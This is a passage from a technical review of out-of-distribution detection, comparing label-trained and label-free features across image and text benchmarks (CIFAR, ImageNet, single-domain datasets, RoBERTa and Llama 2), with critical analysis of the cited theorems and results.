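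The diffusion detector's poor results on the adjacent benchmark may also come from weighting. The detector compares an image with a reconstruction and doesn't depend on a compressed representation learned for some other task. The visible squares of the checkerboard show parts of the eyes and mouth, so the network may be able to restore an expression it has never seen in training. The reconstruction error would then be low even though the expression was visible throughout.

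It is also unclear how much ordinary encoders compress. Yang and colleagues rely on the theory that networks first fit their task and then discard irrelevant information. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the evidence as inconsistent. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression after the fitting phase. Some of the observed compression may come from particular activation functions, such as the sigmoid, according to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026).

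*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in many networks without randomness, the mutual information I(x; z) is either infinite or a constant that training can't change. Such networks can store information in arbitrarily fine variations of their output. For example, an encoder might output a person's number from 1 to 8 plus a thousandth of the expression's number, so that 3.002 means person 3 with expression 2. This preserves both the person and the expression, but if a second output varies by 0.1 with the lighting, the lighting will dominate the distance between two photographs of the same person.

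A detector can therefore be almost insensitive to a label without having lost any information about it. The adjacent benchmark reports only the detectors' scores, so it doesn't show whether the information was lost or was kept but not used. Yang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to choose among versions of each label-free encoder during training, but they don't report its accuracy, which would show how much class information the vectors contained in usable form.

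### When labels help most

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compare training with and without labels in a single mathematical framework:

1. Treat every altered copy of every ID image as a point in a graph.
2. Without labels, link two points according to how likely they are to be copies of the same image. With labels, also link points whose original images belong to the same class, and give these links a weight φ.
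3. Represent each point by k numbers, chosen so that their products reproduce the strengths of the links as closely as possible. Training a network to bring linked images together gives the same solution.
4. Place each OOD image according to its similarity to the ID images.
5. Find the linear classifier that best separates the ID and OOD vectors, and measure its error.

Their main result concerns G, the amount by which labels reduce an upper bound on this error. With N ID points and M OOD points, the simplified form is

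G ≥ (Cφ / (N + M)) · [1 + ‖A_OI‖² · (2N² − ‖A‖²)] · ‖q‖²

C is a positive constant. A contains the strengths of the unlabelled links among ID points, A_OI contains those between OOD and ID points, and q describes how strongly the ID points are linked to each class. ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The guaranteed benefit grows with ‖A_OI‖², so labels should help most when OOD images are similar to ID images. If the OOD images are very different from the ID images, a representation learned without labels may already separate them.

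In a simulation with three classes of 40 points, labels cut the error from 0.09 to 0 for nearby OOD data. For distant OOD data, the error was 0 with or without labels.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it compares upper bounds on two errors, not the errors themselves, and the proof considers only the effect of adding a small label weight φ. It also assumes a large gap between the k strongest patterns in the graph and the rest, which Du and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Finally, it assumes that the links to the classes lie within the k directions that the unlabelled representation already uses. This second assumption is almost the opposite of label blindness, in which the representation has nothing to do with the classes, so the two theories describe different situations.

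Du and colleagues also report that G rose from 0.01 to 0.09 during training on CIFAR-100 as ‖A‖ fell from 20,191 to 14,810, in line with the formula. But if N is the 50,000 training images, the fall in ‖A‖ changes the bracketed term by only about 4%, so something else must account for most of the ninefold rise.

Their experiments are more useful than the bound because they compare the same type of network trained with and without the label links. The next table gives AUROCs for a nearest-neighbour score, which uses no OOD examples.

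| OOD data | CIFAR-10 as ID, no labels | CIFAR-10 as ID, labels | CIFAR-100 as ID, no labels | CIFAR-100 as ID, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 82.0% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 74.3% |
| SVHN | 88.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 86.3% |
| Textures | 78.3% | 92.9% | 61.7% | 81.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 86.9% | 92.7% | 70.7% | 85.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 85.9% | 92.8% | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.2% | 95.0% | 75.5% | 83.2% |

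Labels helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the results only weakly support the prediction that they help most on near OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, labels added 15.7 points against CIFAR-10 and an average of 12.4 points on the five far datasets. However, the gains on textures and resized LSUN were larger than the gain on CIFAR-10.

Du and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the same kind of features to separate ID from OOD images, using three-quarters of the OOD dataset for training and the rest for testing. A real detector would not have these examples, but the result indicates how much information the features contain. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 85.9% for features learned without labels and 89.0% for features learned with them.

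The encoder trained without labels had therefore kept much of the information needed to separate the two datasets, although its nearest-neighbour score was only 58.6%. Training with labels raised the linear classifier's score by 3.1 points and the nearest-neighbour score by 15.7. Labels probably helped here mostly by increasing the effect of existing differences on the distances, rather than by adding features that the other encoder lacked.

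The exception in the table is SVHN with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, where training with labels lowered the AUROC from 93.9% to 86.3%. The linear classifier separated these two datasets almost perfectly whether or not the features were learned with labels. The features learned with labels therefore still contained the difference between the datasets, but the distances between features reflected it less.

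## What training on labels discards

Training on labels made CIFAR-100 images harder to distinguish from images of house numbers, and it made Elflein and colleagues' energy-based models worse at detecting noise and constant images. A classifier's loss only favors features that help separate the training classes, so training can discard other features that would identify an obviously out-of-distribution image.

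### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Fur and a face are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. In a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

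The plot doesn't settle whether the network had lost the difference between cats and dogs or gave it too little weight, because the difference could survive in a direction with less variance. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues separate the two possibilities by splitting the Mahalanobis method's error, which is 100% minus its AUROC:

1. Train a linear classifier, the oracle, on both ID and OOD features. The error it still makes on new images measures how far the features are indistinguishable.
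2. Find the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features together. Keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gives the Mahalanobis method its highest AUROC. The improvement measures the harm from irrelevant features.
3. Count whatever error remains as other.

Suppose the Mahalanobis method reaches 75%, or 87% with the best directions, and the oracle reaches 90%. Then 10 of the 25 points of error come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant features and 3 from other causes.

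For the two vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested, irrelevant features explained nearly all the error that the oracle avoided. The features contained the necessary information, but the distance gave it too little weight. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to correct the weighting using in-distribution data alone, improved detection with ResNets on ImageNet-OOD but had little effect or made detection worse with transformers.

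Training on labels can't explain all of the oracle's own error on ImageNet-OOD, because that error was still more than 5 points with the largest DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

A further problem with scores based on class probabilities is that they measure uncertainty about the class, which is different from unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure how to label them. Li and colleagues found that such scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifier was also as confident about unfamiliar striped textures as about ID images, so detecting the textures was close to guessing.

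Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble the out-of-distribution inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network detected bottles and cans as out-of-distribution, but not hamsters and mice.

### Domain feature collapse

The loss of information should be worse when all the training images are of one kind. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang et al.) studies classifiers trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite images. If every training image is a tissue slide, recognizing slides doesn't help to classify the tissue, though it would help to reject a photograph of a street.

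Their theorem divides an image into independent class features x_y and domain features x_d. Within the training data, the class depends only on x_y. They prove that any sufficient representation z that minimises the information bottleneck loss then satisfies I(x_d; z) = 0. The proof follows the one for label blindness, since the smallest sufficient representation excludes x_d. As an example, they suggest that a classifier might accept the purple cartoon character Barney as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

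Taken literally, the theorem implies more compression than occurs in real classifiers, whose features vary a good deal within each class. If an image fully determines its class, the smallest sufficient representation is equivalent to the class label. A network that compressed this far would represent every training image by its label alone, even if it had learned from the whole of ImageNet.

The theorem also describes only the training distribution. If every training scan is grey, the training loss doesn't depend on how the network would respond to colour. A colour photograph could therefore still produce very unusual features.

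*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights. Responding to a feature that carries no information about the class increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best model ignores it. An input that differs from a training input only in such features therefore gets the same representation. Deep networks may not behave like this model, so whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

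### New classes and new domains

In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues used 11 single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset to serve as new classes from the same domain. For images from other domains, they used handwritten and house-number digits, textures, scenes, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

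The table gives FPR95 averaged over all the datasets except the rocks. Both studies use the reversed definition, which is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of the OOD images. Lower is still better, and random guessing still gives 95%.

| Features | Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
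| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on labels | Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on labels | Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on labels | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Both, in two stages | Nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Both, in two stages | Mahalanobis distance | 60.0% | 11.8% |

Features trained on labels are better than the frozen features for detecting new classes but much worse for detecting other domains. But the contrast between 38.9% and 0.9% exaggerates how much the ResNet's features have lost, because the Mahalanobis distance reaches 16.2% on the same network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure I(x_d; z), and that a detector can fail even when the information is still present.

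The 2026 study makes a cleaner comparison because it uses the same DINOv2 network and the same Mahalanobis score before and after training on labels. Averaged over eight datasets, FPR95 rose from 1.1% to 22.3% on other domains and fell from 81.2% to 68.3% on new classes.

Some individual results are less striking than the 2025 paper suggests. It reports an FPR95 of 53% for telling handwritten digits from medical images, but its detailed results for colon tissue give 38.2% for digits and 53.0% as the average over all eight foreign datasets. The paper also cites an FPR95 of 41.0% for telling colon tissue from chest X-rays as evidence that nearby domains cause failures. That figure comes from ReAct, a score that limits unusually large feature values. Using the same network's highest class probability as the score gave an FPR95 of 3.3%. Textures were the hardest foreign images for that score,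 at 96.1%, perhaps because they look like close-ups of tissue.

### Filtering by domain first

Since each kind of feature fails where the other does well, Yang and colleagues use them in sequence:

1. Pass the training images through a frozen DINOv2, and measure each one's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour. Set a threshold that 99% of them fall below.
2. Reject any new image whose distance is above the threshold, because it probably comes from another domain.
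3. Score the remaining images using the features of the classifier trained on labels.

With nearest neighbours as the second score, this reduced the FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the result for new classes almost unchanged. DINOv2's huge range of training images may include pictures similar to many of those from the other domains. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to address this concern, and the frozen features separated them from colon tissue with an FPR95 of 0.1%.

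The filter rejects about 1% of familiar images by design, and it works poorly if the training set contains odd images. The rock dataset includes a marble countertop, and outliers like this pushed the threshold so high that the FPR95 on other domains was 52.5%. Lowering the share of accepted training images from 99% to 98% reduced the FPR95 to 27.9%.

Another surprising result is that the two-stage detector does much worse with the Mahalanobis distance than with nearest neighbours. On colon tissue, the FPR95 for other domains was 6.9% with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.2% with nearest neighbours, although the same filter came before both. If the filter fully overrode the second-stage score, the two results should be nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from how the implementation merges the scores.

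### Neural collapse and a teacher network

The 2026 study describes what is lost in geometric terms. A classifier's features vary both between class averages and within each class. With C classes, the averages differ in at most C − 1 directions. Papyan and colleagues found that deep classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which the variation within each class vanishes and the class averages become equally far apart. A ResNet-50 trained on six types of tissue has 2,048 features, but they would vary in only five directions if it collapsed completely.

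Yang and colleagues measure how close a network comes to this with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies in direction i. If the variance is split equally among five directions, the effective rank is 5. The network trained on six colon tissue types had an effective rank of 5.2. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes.

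In 28 of 30 data splits across these six datasets, the features of foreign images still had larger components outside the main directions than ID features did. Whether a detector picks up this difference depends on how it measures distance. Suppose ID features have a standard deviation of 10 in a class direction and 0.1 in another, and a foreign image is shifted by 1 in the second. The shift is ten standard deviations in that direction, but in Euclidean distance it is small compared with the normal variation in the class direction.

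- The ordinary distance barely changes, because familiar images already differ by 10 or more.
- The Mahalanobis distance counts the shift as ten standard deviations, which adds 100 to the squared distance.
- If the detector first adds 1 to every variance, a common way to stabilise the calculation, the shift adds only 0.99.

Yang and colleagues use the last effect to argue that the Mahalanobis distance fails too, but their argument also depends on foreign images having only small components outside the main directions. In their experiments, the Mahalanobis distance did considerably better than nearest neighbours on other domains, with an FPR95 of 25.6% against 35.0%.

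Collapse can't explain every failure either. The rock classifier kept far more directions than the others, with an effective rank about 62 times its number of classes. Yet in the 2025 benchmark, its nearest-neighbour FPR95 on other domains was 61.8%, compared with 13.2% for colon tissue.

To preserve more directions, Yang and colleagues train the classifier with help from a teacher, a frozen DINOv2:

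1. Compute the teacher's vector for each training image and subtract the average vector.
2. Remove the directions in which the class averages differ. The remainder r(x) describes how images vary within a class, including their style and texture.
3. Train the classifier on the labels. At the same time, train a small extra network h to predict r(x) from the classifier's features z.
4. Discard the teacher and h when training ends.

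The loss is

classification loss + λ · [1 − cos(h(z), r(x))]

where cos is the cosine similarity and λ, a weight unrelated to the variance shares above, is 1. The classifier can make the second term small only if its features contain information that the labels don't require. This raised the effective rank for colon tissue from 5.2 to 12.1.

The table gives the average FPR95 over the eight datasets.

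| Network and score | Other domains, labels only | Other domains, with teacher | New classes, labels only | New classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, highest class probability | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis distance | 22.3% | 21.5% | 68.3% | 64.2% |

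The improvement on new classes is more surprising, since r(x) leaves out the differences between the training classes' averages. However, the features that distinguish a held-out class may also vary within the training classes, and r(x) would then retain them. Even so, the best ResNet result on new classes is 59.1%, and Yang and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved. Classification accuracy changed little on most datasets but fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

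When the classifier was also a DINOv2, the teacher lowered the FPR95 of the highest class probability on other domains from 52.5% to 44.4%, but it hardly improved the distance-based scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher helps little when the student started from the same weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on labels had already raised the student's FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance from 1.1% to 22.3%, and the teacher still had much of the information the student had lost.

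### Style and topic in text

Language models show a similar division. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared a density score with a classifier score on 14 pairs of English datasets. The density score was the average log-probability per token from GPT-2, fine-tuned on the in-distribution texts. The classifier score was the highest class probability from RoBERTa, a model of similar size, fine-tuned on the same texts with labels.

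They divide a text x into semantic features s, such as words that express an opinion, and background features b, such as style and genre. If b is independent of both s and the class y, then

p(y | x) = p(s | y) · p(b) · p(y) / [p(s) · p(b)] = p(s | y) · p(y) / p(s)

The background term p(b) cancels out of an ideal classifier's probabilities, so an unfamiliar style can't change them. The density p(x) = p(s) · p(b) depends on both terms. The AUROCs mostly follow this pattern.

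| ID texts | OOD texts | Main change | Density | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Topic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Other Wikipedia categories | Topic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Style | 97.9% | 66.2% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Genre | 98.7% | 57.5% |

The classifier did better on both pairs with new topics, and the density did better on 11 of the 12 pairs that differed mainly in background. But a low AUROC isn't always a fault. The classifier trained on short film reviews labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than for film reviews. A detector meant to flag inputs that the classifier can't handle wouldn't need to flag most of them.

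Repetition raises a text's density score much as smoothness raises an image's. When one sentence in each test text ended with "and true is true" repeated five times, the density score's AUROC was 19.6%. A language model predicts repeated words easily, so the altered texts tended to receive higher density scores than the originals.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa's features before and after training on labels and found the same trade-off as in images. With online discussion posts as the ID data and RTE, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, as the OOD data, FPR95 (by the standard definition) was 0% for the frozen features and 24.8% for the best network fine-tuned on labels. But when some topics were held out from a news collection, ordinary fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 81.6% to 92.5%.

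They recommend stopping fine-tuning early to limit the loss. In one version of the test with discussion posts, the AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the training data to 91.9% after ten.

Raw likelihood remains unreliable even with larger language models. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used the likelihood from a Llama 2 model to tell discussion posts from short film reviews and got an AUROC of 0.8%. The posts are much longer, and every extra word lowers the total probability. Comparing the likelihoods of the fine-tuned model and the original pretrained model raised the AUROC to 100%. This comparison is the text equivalent of subtracting a matched background model, and it needs no labels.

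The ratio did less well on spam, reaching 86.6% on a collection of text messages, compared with 96.0% for the likelihood alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose, so the pretrained model is a poor background model for their messages.

Distances between features also remain useful in large language models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned these models to generate text and found that a simple cosine distance outperformed other detectors.

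### Training sets with many classes

The worst failures of supervised detectors come from networks trained on three classes or a single domain. With a broader training set, more features help to predict the class, so training favours keeping them. In ImageNet, for example, water in the background makes a ship more likely than a sofa. The collapse theorem's independence assumption then no longer holds. Yang and colleagues accept that the failure rarely appears with such training sets.

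More classes also require finer distinctions. A network that only has to separate cats from airplanes and trucks can treat all furry animals alike, but one that also has to recognise many dog breeds can't. Li and colleagues, who are critical of supervised detectors in general, agree that extensive pretraining on many classes usually improves them.

Results from digital assistants point the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared the likelihood ratio from Llama 2 with a detector trained on the labels of users' requests. The AUROCs were these:

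| Dataset | Training classes | Likelihood ratio, no labels | Detector trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 5 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| ROSTD | 13 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 91.7% | 98.2% |

They suggest that the detector did so well on CLINC150 because that dataset has many more classes to learn from. Three datasets are too few to confirm this, and the ratio left almost no room for improvement on the other two.

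A classifier can rely on the object and neglect the background even when its training set is fairly broad, as *Background Matters* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2023) shows with examples from a CIFAR-100 classifier. The paper's method first labels each pixel as object or background according to how strongly it supports the correct class. It then trains a network, using only ID images, to recognise the original classes plus one extra class for background. At test time, it adds the background class's score to an existing detector's score, so that an image's background as well as its object can mark it as OOD.
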